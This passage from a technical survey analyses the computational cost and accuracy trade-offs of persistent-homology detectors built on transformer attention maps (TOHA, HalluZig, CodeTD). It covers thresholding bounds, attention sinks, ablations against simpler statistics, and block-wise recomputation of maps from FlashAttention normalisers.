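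| 0.05 | 2.6 million | 24.9 million |
| 0.01 | 13.1 million | 649 million |
| 0.001 | 131 million | 65.5 billion |

At t = 0.05 and 131,072 tokens, the limit on triangles is about 15 million times smaller than the full count, and close to the 22.2 million triangles in the full complex on 512 tokens. The same argument limits the tetrahedra needed for H2 to n × C(20, 3), or 149 million, while the full complex on just 512 tokens has 2.8 billion.

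These limits grow linearly with n for any model or text. A head reaches them only if attention is split equally among 20 earlier tokens in nearly every row, so real heads should have fewer edges and triangles. The limits also hold for head-averaged maps, since an average of rows that sum to 1 also sums to 1.

### Thresholding: how far the barcode moves

To find the error, suppose the program caps the distances instead of deleting edges:

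d′_ij = min(d_ij, 1 − t)

A link with weight t or more keeps its distance. A link with a smaller weight a moves from 1 − a to 1 − t, a change of t − a, which is at most t. Let K_r be the complex at distance r before the cap and K′_r the complex after it. Since no distance grows and none shrinks by more than t,

K_r ⊆ K′_r ⊆ K_(r+t)

By the stability theorem for persistent homology, this limits how much the barcode can change. In the version Sheehy states, if two filtrations A and B satisfy A_(α/c) ⊆ B_α ⊆ A_(cα) at every scale α, the ends of the bars in their barcodes differ by at most a factor of c. Setting α = e^r turns a shift of t in r into a factor of e^t in α, so here the bottleneck distance between the two barcodes is at most t. This means the bars can be matched so that corresponding ends differ by at most t, with only bars of length up to 2t left unmatched. The argument does not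 require a metric.

The effect of this change on each bar can be stated exactly. The two filtrations agree at every distance below 1 − t. At 1 − t all the remaining edges enter together and fill every loop, so a bar that ends before 1 − t is unchanged, a bar that crosses 1 − t ends there, and a bar that starts later disappears. The program can therefore skip the weak edges, compute the barcode of the surviving graph, and close any open bars at 1 − t, except for the one H0 bar that never ends.

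In the four-token example, t = 0.25 removes the edges 1–3 and 2–4. The loop still opens at 0.7 but ends at 0.75 instead of 0.8, and H0 is unchanged. Setting t = 0.35 also removes edge 1–4, and the loop disappears.

### When small errors add up

The limit of t applies to each bar, but many detectors add up the bar lengths. An H0 barcode for 131,072 tokens has 131,071 finite bars, so if each changes by up to 0.05, their sum can change by up to 6,554. Their mean can change by no more than 0.05, but that is small only if the means for the texts a classifier must separate differ by more. TOHA's score has the same limit. H0 doesn't need a threshold for speed, since it requires only a spanning tree.

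Thresholding can cause larger errors in sums of H1 bar lengths because the number of bars is not known beforehand. If a million loops opened at weights below t, each with a bar of length 0.001, thresholding would remove bars with a total length of 1,000. It can also greatly change the number of bars and the entropy of their lengths. The length of the longest bar is safer because it changes by at most t.

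### Attention spreads out as texts grow

A fixed threshold works only if the useful links stay above it. Consider a row in which one token has a score Δ higher than each of the n − 1 others. Its attention weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

To keep this weight at or above 0.05, the lead Δ must be at least 3.3 for 512 tokens, 8.8 for 131,072 and 10.9 for about a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the required lead grows with ln n, where n is the number of tokens.

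A trained model can't increase its scores without limit. If the highest and lowest scores in a row of n tokens differ by at most Δ, no weight in that row can exceed e^Δ/n. With Δ = 10, no weight reaches 0.05 in a row of more than about 440,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that under softmax, the standard formula for attention weights, the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n at a fixed temperature. According to *DashAttention* (2026), the entropy of softmax attention grows like log n, as it would if the attention were spread evenly.

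These results describe what must eventually happen as inputs grow, while measurements show how much attention spreads at lengths in use. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the document that answers a query among up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. They examined attention from the last token of the query, just before the model begins its answer. In layer 19, the right document supplied 91% of the attention output when there were 500 documents and 1% when there were 10,000.

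At that size, the right document received 0.0018 of the layer's attention. When Gollapudi and colleagues multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, its share rose to 0.019. Both values are for the whole document, so its individual tokens receive even less, and a threshold of 0.05 would typically remove all its links to the query's last token. A threshold of 0.001 might keep some of them, but it allows up to 65.5 billion triangles for 131,072 tokens.

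The evidence comes from small models trained with only 256 documents per corpus and tested on much longer inputs. A second model, with 360 million parameters, showed the same pattern. A larger model trained on long texts may keep its attention more focused. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash, whose accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000, but they could not examine its attention.

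Averaging heads can spread attention further. If one head in a layer of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.5 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.016, below a threshold of 0.05. *DashAttention* includes a theorem that averaging softmax heads is dispersive, so the head-averaged maps in HalluZig are poorly suited to a fixed threshold.

### Attention sinks

Many heads concentrate on the first token of a text, which often only marks the beginning, and attend less to the rest. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep tokens from mixing so much information that their representations become too similar in deep models and long texts.

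They counted the heads in three Llama 3.1 models that give the first token an average weight above 0.8, using 170 prompts.

| Model | Heads | Share with a strong sink | Remaining heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% | 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% | 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% | 3,501 |

An attention sink simplifies the topology. A row that puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token has 0.2 left, so at most four other links can reach 0.05. If every row were like this, a head with 131,072 tokens would keep at most about 655,000 edges and 1.3 million triangles at that threshold. It would also have no H1 bars, like the star-shaped BERT head, because every link to the first token would enter the filtration before any other link.

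Such a head is easy to process but gives a detector little useful information, because its H0 barcode records only how strongly each token attends to the sink. In TOHA, the first token belongs to the prompt, so a response token attached to the sink counts as attached to the prompt, regardless of the response's content.

The exceptions to a head's default attention pattern may be more informative than the default. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the first token by default but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Both kinds of link are strong, so a threshold would keep them, and the H0 tree would show where the head switched.

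Researchers disagree about whether longer contexts produce more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters at different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many at longer lengths. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the share of sinks stays stable as the maximum length grows if training also includes short sequences, and collapses if training uses only long ones. The number of sinks in a million-token model may therefore depend more on its training than on its context length.

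Changes in architecture can also remove sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a result by Qiu and colleagues, who added a gate that lets a head reduce its output instead of sending attention to a sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce this in their own models, which had only about a million parameters. The gate acts after the attention weights are computed, so the rows still sum to 1 and the n/t limit still holds. But attention that used to go to the sink now goes to other tokens, so a thresholded graph may have more edges and loops.

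### A fixed threshold or a fixed percentage

Samaga and colleagues keep the strongest 10% of edges instead of choosing a fixed cut-off weight, and they also tested 5%, 20% and 30%. The cut-off then falls as attention spreads out. But the number of edges kept from a map with n rows, about n²/20, still grows quadratically. Their weights can't add up to more than n, so the weakest is at most about 20/n.

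| Tokens | Edges with t = 0.05, at most | Edges with the strongest 10% | Weakest link in the 10%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10,240 | 13,082 | 0.039 |
| 4,096 | 81,920 | 839,000 | 0.0049 |
| 131,072 | 2.6 million | 859 million | 0.00015 |

At around 400 tokens, the two rules allow the same number of edges, so experiments on short texts can't show which is better for long ones. At 131,072 tokens, the percentage rule keeps over 300 times as many edges as the other. HalluZig doesn't fill in triangles, but a method that did would have to handle about 375 billion triangles per map if the remaining edges were spread at random. Samaga and colleagues name the computation needed for long sequences as their main limitation.

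Lowering t in proportion to 1/n to keep up with the spreading would lead to the same problem, because the limit n/t would then grow as n² and the triangle limit as n³.

Another option is to keep the k strongest links in each row, leaving out each token's attention to itself. The graph then has at most nk edges and, under a causal mask, n × C(k, 2) triangles. With k = 20, these are the same limits as for t = 0.05. Each dropped link has at least k others in its row that are at least as strong, so its weight is at most 1/(k + 1), or 0.048 for k = 20. Moving the dropped links to distance 1 therefore shifts the barcode by at most 0.048. Under a causal mask the graph also stays connected, because every token except the first keeps its strongest link to an earlier one. With a fixed threshold, a token whose attention is spread thinly can lose all its links.

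Keeping the strongest links in each row can retain a link that is weak in absolute terms. With 5,000 documents, Gollapudi and colleagues found that for 33% of queries, at least one head in layer 19 gave its highest score to a token from the right document. With 10,000 documents this fell to 8%, so the ranking deteriorates too. The error limit of 0.048 is also of little use if all the informative weights are smaller. Whether the strongest links per row are enough for a detector therefore needs to be tested experimentally.

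In top-k sparse attention, each row has at most k nonzero weights, so the nk limit holds without approximation. Another option is α-entmax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proves that, with α-entmax, k important tokens can each keep a weight of about 1/k at any text length if their scores are far enough above the rest. A fixed threshold somewhat below 1/k would then keep those links however long the text is.

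## How much accuracy is lost by computing less

A bound on how far the barcode moves doesn't show whether a detector still works, because its classifier may depend on the weak links that a threshold drops, or may ignore most of the barcode. Finding out requires removing part of the computation and measuring the accuracy again. Several detectors' developers have done this, but only on short texts.

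Most of them report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Here it is scaled from 0 to 100, and guessing gives 50.

### Fewer heads

On the BLiMP sentence pairs, using every head took the most computation and was the least accurate option. Cherniavskii and colleagues had each head vote for the sentence it scored as grammatical, using either the mean H0 bar or RTD. The table shows the percentage of pairs each group of heads got right. Guessing would get 50%, and human annotators got 88.6%.

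| Heads that vote | BERT, mean H0 bar | BERT, RTD | RoBERTa, mean H0 bar | RoBERTa, RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Best single head | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| Best head for each grammatical phenomenon | 81.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Best ensemble | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

The ensembles had between 9 and 59 heads, so they use between a sixteenth and two fifths of the barcodes required for all heads. To find these heads, Cherniavskii and colleagues generated up to 100 extra pairs for each of the 67 sentence types and scored them with every head. They started from single heads, added two at a time as long as accuracy rose, and kept the 40 best candidates at each step. The extra pairs amount to a tenth of BLiMP, so at the speed measured on BLiMP, computing their barcodes would take about 15 minutes for H0 and an hour and a half for RTD. Some phenomena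 need far less data. RoBERTa's ensemble reached 90% accuracy on anaphor agreement with one extra pair per phenomenon.

The accuracy of the vote of all 144 heads may be lower than it has to be. The search also determines, for each head, whether a lower or a higher score marks the grammatical sentence. If all 144 heads follow the same rule, some of their votes are reversed, and correcting those votes might help as much as removing the heads. All the accuracies in the table are the best of five runs, so a typical run would score somewhat lower.

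Cherniavskii and colleagues found that fewer than 40 of BERT's 144 heads gave satisfactory results on CoLA, where a classifier judges single sentences. They ranked each head by how strongly its best feature correlated with the correct labels. Two heads that carry the same information can both rank near the top, so a better selection might need fewer heads.

TOHA uses at most ten heads, and *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* reports strong results even with one. It also gives results for a classifier trained on the divergences of all heads, and for a version that averages the four heads with the strongest tendency to copy earlier text. The table compares their AUC on two question-answering data sets.

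| Heads | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024, trained classifier | 86 | 98 | 75 | 96 |
| At most 10, averaged | 76 | 89 | 65 | 90 |
| 4 copying heads, averaged | 66 | 77 | 62 | 89 |

Using ten heads instead of all of them loses 6 to 10 points but avoids computing 99% of the barcodes. Some of that loss may come from replacing a trained classifier with a plain average, since the first two rows differ in that as well as in the number of heads. The copying heads can be found without labelled hallucinations. For Llama-2-7B they did almost as well as the selected heads, but for Mistral-7B they lost another 10 to 12 points.

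CodeTD starts with 6,144 features from all heads of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its classifier used only about a quarter of them. Voronkova and colleagues then kept the most important 5%, trained a new classifier on those, and found no significant loss on MBPP. They do not make clear whether they used the test problems when ranking the features, which would make the result too favourable.

Keeping 5% of the features leaves about 307, and if each comes from a different head, the program still needs the attention maps of 30% of the heads. The saving is larger for the barcodes, because at most 307 of the original 4,096 divergences are left to compute.

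### Components without loops

Two comparisons seem to show that H1 is worth its cost, but neither isolates it.

On BLiMP, the best RTD ensemble scored 88.9% and the best H0 ensemble 87.8%. For BERT the gap was 1.5 points. RTD took about 6.5 times as long as H0 on these sentences and would take 39 times as long on a 512-token text. With a single head, RTD was no better than H0, and for RoBERTa it was slightly worse. RTD's higher score may also come from comparing the two sentences directly, in which case it is little evidence that loops within one attention graph are useful. Cherniavskii and colleagues also tried H2 and H3 in preliminary experiments and found them less helpful.

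The other comparison is on classifying single sentences. Cherniavskii and colleagues scored the classifiers with Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the labels. The table gives development set results, then test set results, for BERT models that were not trained on the task. For English, the second number is for a set of sentences from other sources.

| Data set | No topology | Mean H0 bars | All features |
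|---|---|---|---|
| English (CoLA) | 0.037 / 0.082 | 0.338 / 0.372 | 0.420 / 0.420 |
| Italian (ItaCoLA) | 0.032 / 0.140 | 0.124 / 0.055 | 0.478 / 0.352 |
| Swedish (DaLAJ) | 0.183 / 0.188 | 0.387 / 0.169 | 0.243 / 0.289 |

The mean H0 bars provide most of the improvement in English but little in Italian, and on the Italian and Swedish test sets they do slightly worse than using no topological features. The full feature set does better on all three test sets, but it also includes the threshold counts and the distances to attention patterns, so the gain may not come from H1.

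Cherniavskii and colleagues also examined which features mattered in a BERT model they had trained on CoLA. They compressed the features into 100 combinations and estimated how much each one influenced the classifier. The most influential had about five times the weight of the next and consisted mainly of vertex degrees and of edge and component counts from the last layer. These can all be computed without triangles. With this combination alone, the classifier reached a correlation of 0.609 on the development set, compared with 0.632 with all 100. On sentences from other sources it reached only 0.482, below the 0.536 that the trained BERT model scored without topological features.

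CodeTD provides a cleaner test. Voronkova and colleagues first trained a classifier on tokens' attention to themselves, averaged separately over the prompt and the generated code. They then added the H0 divergences, followed by the H1 divergences. These are the AUC values for four models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | Benchmark | Self-attention averages | With H0 | With H0 and H1 |
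|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | HumanEval | 83.4 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
| StarCoder2-7B | MBPP | 80.1 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MBPP | 81.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP | 76.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | HumanEval | 79.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | MBPP | 80.4 | 79.5 | 80.7 |

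On average, H0 adds 0.8 points to the AUC and H1 adds another 0.4. H1 raises the AUC in five rows and lowers it in three, and every change is smaller than the standard deviation across the five test folds. For two smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, H0 and H1 together add 1.8 to 5.8 points to the self-attention averages.

H1 helped more when the classifier was tested on a benchmark other than the one it was trained on. Across eight of these tests, it added an average of 1.3 points on top of the 2.0 from H0. The individual changes ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.4, and the results have no error margins. H1 may therefore make a detector more robust to new kinds of problem, but eight results that vary this much are weak evidence for including the step that takes the most computation.

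Voronkova and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why H1 might help distinguish correct from incorrect code. They argue that correct code follows the prompt closely, so triangles soon fill the loops that run from the prompt through the code and back, while in incorrect code these loops stay open for longer. Their examples are mixed. In one CodeLlama head, the H1 barcode was empty for all four solutions shown, correct and incorrect. In another, the correct solutions had more and longer H1 bars. The second head was measured in the other direction, with the prompt attaching to the code, so it doesn't contradict the argument, but it does show that long loops don't always indicate incorrect code.

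CodeTD also beat TOHA on generated code, by 2 to 11 points of AUC. The self-attention averages alone beat TOHA in all eight settings in the table, so CodeTD's advantage need not come from H1 or from computing the divergence of more heads.

### Fewer links and layers

Removing links can improve accuracy. TOHA ignores all attention between prompt tokens, and *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* tests this choice by putting those links back and using the length of the ordinary minimum spanning tree. The model names in that comparison appear to be swapped, because the values given for each model match the other model's main results. With the names corrected, the AUC values are:

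| Model | Data set | Whole spanning tree | Prompt links ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 75 | 90 |
| Llama-2-7B | MS MARCO | 38 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 60 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 37 | 76 |

An AUC below 50 means the score ranks answers in the wrong order more often than not. Reversing the score on MS MARCO would give AUCs of 62 and 63, close to the divergence's AUC for Llama-2-7B but well below it for Mistral-7B. For a long prompt with a short answer, the more accurate version also needs only a small fraction of the attention weights.

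Samaga and colleagues varied the share of links that HalluZig keeps in each layer. With persistence images as the summary, the AUC was 73.5 with the strongest 30% of links, 72.8 with 20%, 73.4 with 10% and 71.5 with 5%. Keeping 5% instead of 30% reduces the number of links to a sixth and lowers the worst-case bound for the zigzag computation by a factor of about 70.

The results rule out a collapse in accuracy at a 5% share, but the test is too small to detect a loss of a few points. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/92, so the test set appears to hold 92 passages. By a standard formula, an AUC near 73 on a set of that size has an uncertainty of about 5 points. The other summaries vary more. With persistence entropy, the AUC fell from 74.4 to 67.0 when the share went from 20% to 10%, then rose to 74.8 at 5%. There is no obvious reason for 10% to do worse than both 5% and 20%, so the drop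 is probably noise.

Samaga and colleagues computed the zigzag barcode up to different depths of Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and with the first 70% of the layers they reached more than 98% of the full F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that are correctly flagged with the share of passages in the target class that are flagged. A high F1 is easy to reach on this data, however. The published detection rates suggest that 56 of the 92 passages belong to the target class, so a program that flagged every passage would have an F1 of about 76, which is 92% to 94% of HalluZig's best scores for these two models.

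Tracking loops from one layer to the next seems to matter more than the last layers do. Samaga and colleagues tested a version that computes an ordinary barcode for each layer separately, and the full method's F1 score was 12.78% higher.

### Shorter texts and other models

The number of tokens affects the cost more than anything else, so a detector that reads only part of a text would save the most. Voronkova and colleagues report the AUC of CodeTD for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on parts of different lengths:

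| Tokens used | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63.3 ± 3.4 |
| 300 | 67.3 ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 65.6 ± 4.8 |
| All | 69.0 ± 2.0 |

The same four results appear in two appendices that describe different experiments. In one, the model stops after 100, 300 or 500 generated tokens. In the other, the program cuts the whole sequence into windows of at most that many tokens, runs the model on each window separately and joins the features.

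In a long text, stopping early misses any error that comes later. Windows cover the whole text, and splitting 4,000 tokens into windows of 500 would cut the number of pairs to about an eighth and triangles to about a sixty-fourth. But a window that contains none of the prompt can't show how well the code is attached to the prompt. Until someone repeats both experiments, the table is weak evidence for either method.

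There is little evidence about longer prompts. For prompts of more than 500 tokens, CodeTD's AUC ranged from 56 to 96 depending on the model, with standard deviations of up to 16.5 points. The highest value came from StarCoder2-7B, whose long-prompt group contained only two positive examples.

A more promising way to reduce computation is to take the attention maps from a different model than the one that generated the text, so a small model could be used to check the output of a large one. Voronkova and colleagues tried several combinations and got the best results for most code generators with maps from Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B, which did better than DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a model about five times its size. StarCoder2-7B was consistently the worst, so the choice of model clearly matters, but size doesn't reliably predict which model will work best.

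Samaga and colleagues found something similar for summaries written by Llama-2-7B. HalluZig had an AUC of 73.4 with Llama-2-7B's own attention maps, 72.9 with maps from Llama-2-13B, and 74.5 with maps from Mistral-7B. But Llama-2-7B is itself a small model. Maps from a small model may work less well on text from a much larger one, whose mistakes could be harder to detect.

### Cheaper statistics of the same maps

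A barcode is unnecessary if a simple statistic of the attention map detects errors just as well. Several alternatives, including the eigenvalues and the determinant, are easy to compute under a causal mask. The mask makes the attention map triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are the tokens' attention weights to themselves, and its determinant is their product. A program can compute both from the diagonal alone, so the work grows with n instead of n².

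LLM-Check, a detector by Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues, has an attention score based on this determinant. Jakub Binkowski and colleagues proposed using the largest eigenvalues of either the map or its Laplacian, the diagonal matrix of the tokens' degrees minus the map. The Laplacian is also triangular, so computing its eigenvalues takes only one extra sum per token. The sums take on the order of n² additions in total, the same growth as Prim's algorithm for H0, but a GPU can do the additions in parallel.

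CodeTD had a higher AUC than the Laplacian eigenvalues in 14 of 15 combinations of model and Python benchmark, and its average lead over all 15 was 2.6 points. Voronkova and colleagues used the same type of classifier and the same number of features for both methods. Much of CodeTD's advantage doesn't come from topology. In the eight settings of the CodeTD ablation, the complete detector's average AUC was 2.9 points higher than that of the Laplacian eigenvalues, and the self-attention averages alone scored 1.8 points higher.

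Those averages also beat the eigenvalues of the map itself by 6.2 points, although both come from the same diagonal. This is probably because CodeTD averages the prompt and the generated code separately, while a list of the largest eigenvalues doesn't show which part of the text each one came from.

HalluZig's advantage over the Laplacian eigenvalues depends on whether one reports the best result from several random seeds, as Samaga and colleagues do in their main tables, or the mean of five, as they do in an appendix. The table below uses persistence images.

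| Data set | Model | Laplacian eigenvalues | HalluZig, best seed | HalluZig, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.3 | 71.2 | 67.3 ± 2.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 73.3 | 65.9 ± 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.9 | 64.1 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |

On NQ-Open, HalluZig's mean score is lower for both models than that of the eigenvalue method, which needs less computation. On TruthfulQA it is higher, but the labels there were very uneven. Samaga and colleagues report 711 answers with one label and 91 with the other, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain only about 18 answers with the rarer label. Averaging the heads may also have lowered HalluZig's scores, since the eigenvalue method uses every head separately.

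LLM-Check's attention score has generally been less accurate than HalluZig and TOHA. On a set of annotated Wikipedia-style passages, it had an AUC of 68 to 72, compared with a mean of about 79 for HalluZig. Samaga and colleagues took LLM-Check's numbers from its original paper, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same passages. In the main experiments of *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, LLM-Check scored between 44 and 61, and TOHA scored higher in 20 of 21 settings and tied in the other. However, LLM-Check needs no labelled examples, while TOHA used 100 to choose its attention heads.

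The same source compares several statistics by training a classifier on the values from all heads. These are the AUC values, without error margins:

| Statistic | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 65 | 61 | 62 | 64 |
| Entropy of the attention weights | 75 | 77 | 38 | 68 |
| Spectral norm | 73 | 72 | 49 | 64 |
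| Ordinary barcode and graph features | 67 | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| TOHA's divergence | 86 | 98 | 75 | 96 |

Ordinary barcode features are not clearly better than the other statistics in the table. For Mistral-7B they do worse than entropy, which takes a single pass over the map. TOHA's divergence does clearly better than the others, but it is the only one that separates the prompt from the answer, so its lead could come from that separation rather than the spanning forest.

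Lookback Lens, another hallucination detector, uses the ratio between the attention a new token gives to the prompt and the attention it gives to the text generated so far. Like TOHA, it separates the prompt from the response, but it involves no topology. With the same procedure for choosing heads, the ratio had an AUC of 76 for Llama-2-7B on CoQA, compared with 90 for TOHA. In three other settings, TOHA led by 8 to 11 points. This is the best evidence that the forest itself is useful. The forest also adds little computation, because both methods read the response rows once, Lookback Lens to add up the weights and TOHA mainly to find the strongest link to the prompt.

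A graph neural network could learn directly from the attention graph instead of from a fixed summary. Voronkova and colleagues reject this option because training would require too much storage. They estimate 21 to 31 GB for the HumanEval solutions using only the last layer's maps, and far more using all layers. Dropping weak links would reduce this considerably. Their objection is about storage, so it doesn't show whether such a network would be more accurate than CodeTD.

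The alternative to TOHA that needs the least computation takes the highest entropy among the model's predictions for the answer's tokens. The model makes these predictions anyway, and the method doesn't need attention maps. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* compares the two methods in 21 settings. TOHA had the higher AUC in 15, the lower in three and the same in three. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a given passage, TOHA's AUC was 10 to 30 points higher. On the summaries in the CNN/DM and Recent News set, the two methods differed by at most 3 points. On XSum, another summarisation set, TOHA scored up to 12 points higher in some settings and up to 5 points lower in others.

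## Extrapolating to long contexts and the largest models

The first obstacle to computing a barcode for a long text is obtaining the attention maps, because the software that runs current models never stores a complete map.

### Attention without a stored map

Most models now compute attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that carries out every step. The best known is FlashAttention. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Its speed depends mainly on how much data moves to and from the large memory, according to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient language models. FlashAttention therefore loads a small block of queries and keys into the fast memory, computes their scores, adds their contribution to the output and discards the scores.

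Softmax divides each weight by a sum over the whole row, but the kernel processes only part of the row at a time. For each row, the kernel therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of exp(s − m) over the scores s so far. When a block contains a larger score m′, the kernel multiplies ℓ and the partial output by exp(m − m′) and continues.

Suppose a row has scores 2 and 1 in the first block and 3 in the second. After the first block, m = 2 and ℓ = 1 + e^(−1) = 1.368. The second block raises m to 3, so ℓ becomes 1.368 × e^(−1) + 1 = 1.503. The kernel can then store one number for the row, the normaliser

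L_i = m + log ℓ

which is 3.408 here. As *DART* (2026) explains, the normaliser and the scores are enough to recover the attention weights exactly:

a_ij = exp(s_ij − L_i)

In the example, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

This method reduces the memory for attention from order n² to order n (*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, 2025). It also computes the same output two to four times faster, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

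Switching the kernel off loses both advantages, but the loss of speed is tolerable. When Llama 3.1 405B processes a text of 131,072 tokens, attention accounts for about 40% of the operations, so if attention ran two to four times slower, the whole run would take roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as long.

Memory is a bigger problem. One attention map for 131,072 tokens takes 34 GB in 16-bit numbers, or 17 GB if the software stores only the lower triangle. The table gives the smaller figure multiplied by the number of heads.

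| Model | Attention maps per text | Memory for all lower triangles |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 1,024 | 18 TB |
| CodeLlama-34B | 3,072 | 53 TB |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 7,808 | 134 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 277 TB |

A model's number of parameters does not reliably predict its number of attention maps. DeepSeek-R1 is larger than Llama 3.1 405B but has 61 layers instead of 126, with 128 heads per layer in both models, because most of its parameters lie outside attention. At about a million tokens, every figure in the last column would be 64 times as large, reaching nearly 18 petabytes for Llama 3.1 405B.

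A program could process one head at a time, extracting its map, computing the barcode and then overwriting the map, which would need only 17 GB at a time. But ordinary attention code computes all the heads of a layer together, and for Llama 3.1 405B the lower triangles of one layer's maps take 2.2 TB.

### Rebuilding the map block by block

A better solution is to leave the fused kernel on and recompute the weights afterwards, a few rows at a time:

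1. Run the model as usual. For each head, save the queries, the keys and the row normalisers L_i.
2. Take a block of rows, for instance 1,024 tokens, and multiply their queries by the keys of all tokens up to that point. This gives the scores s_ij.
3. Subtract L_i from each score. The result is the logarithm of the attention weight.
4. For H0, combine the block's edges with the spanning forest of all earlier edges, and keep only the edges of the new forest. For H1 with an attention threshold t, add every edge whose log weight is at least log t to a list. For t = 0.05, log t is about −3.0.
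5. Discard the block and continue with the next one.

Logarithms preserve the order of the weights, so the program can use them to rank the edges without calculating billions of exponentials. Using logarithms also avoids subtracting tiny weights from 1, where rounding would make weak links indistinguishable.

With vectors of length 128, the saved queries, keys and normalisers take about 68 MB per head for 131,072 tokens, 250 times less than the lower triangle. The largest block takes 537 MB at four bytes per score, and the forest takes a few megabytes. The program can also finish each layer before the model starts the next, so it only has to store one layer's queries at a time.

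*Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes a similar calculation for a different purpose. It modifies FlashAttention to return the total attention each token receives, which is the sum of a column of the map. The kernel computes the weights in blocks and adds up each block's columns without ever storing the whole map. Computing a spanning forest takes more work than computing a sum, but the program reads the blocks in the same way.

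HalluZig would need an additional pass because it keeps the strongest 10% of the links in each layer, and identifying them requires the weights from the whole map. A program could first count how many weights fall into each range, derive the cut-off from the counts, and then recompute the blocks to collect the links. This solves the memory problem for the maps but not for the links. With 859 million links in each of 126 layers, the zigzag sequence could contain up to 216 billion additions and deletions.

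### Why the forest stays exact

The final H0 barcode is exact, even though the program discards edges before seeing the rest of the map. It drops an edge from the forest only if earlier edges already connect its two ends through a path whose edges are all no longer than the edge itself. Together, the path and the dropped edge form a cycle in which that edge is a longest edge. Later blocks only add edges, so this cycle also exists in the complete graph. A minimum spanning tree can always be built without a longest edge of a cycle, so dropping the edge doesn't change the barcode.

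In the four-token example, the program has read the edges 1–2 (0.3), 2–3 (0.4) and 1–3 (0.8) after three rows. It drops 1–3 because shorter edges already connect tokens 1 and 3 through token 2. The fourth row contains 3–4 (0.5), 1–4 (0.7) and 2–4 (0.9), and the program adds only 3–4 to the forest. The bars end at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, as before.

H1 has no such shortcut, because an edge that isn't needed to connect tokens may still open or fill a loop. Without a threshold, the program has to store all the edges or recompute them as needed.

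### The cost of recomputing

According to *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025), for each block FlashAttention-2 performs two matrix multiplications that take equal amounts of computation. The first produces the scores, and the second applies the weights to the values. Recomputing every map requires only the weights, so it can skip the second multiplication and takes about half as many operations as attention itself. Both operation counts grow as n² times the length of the query vectors. For Llama 3.1 405B and 131,072 tokens, recomputation takes about 3.5 × 10^16 operations, which adds about 20% to the roughly 1.8 × 10^17 of the model's own run.

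*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing many heads together doesn't save work in general, even though a layer adds up its heads' outputs and known methods can compute a sum of matrix products faster than each product separately. The proof uses a transformer in which each head handles one part of a search for three vectors with no position where all three have a 1. Computer scientists believe that this search has no fast solution. If they are right, a transformer with L layers of H heads needs about LHn² steps for n tokens, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

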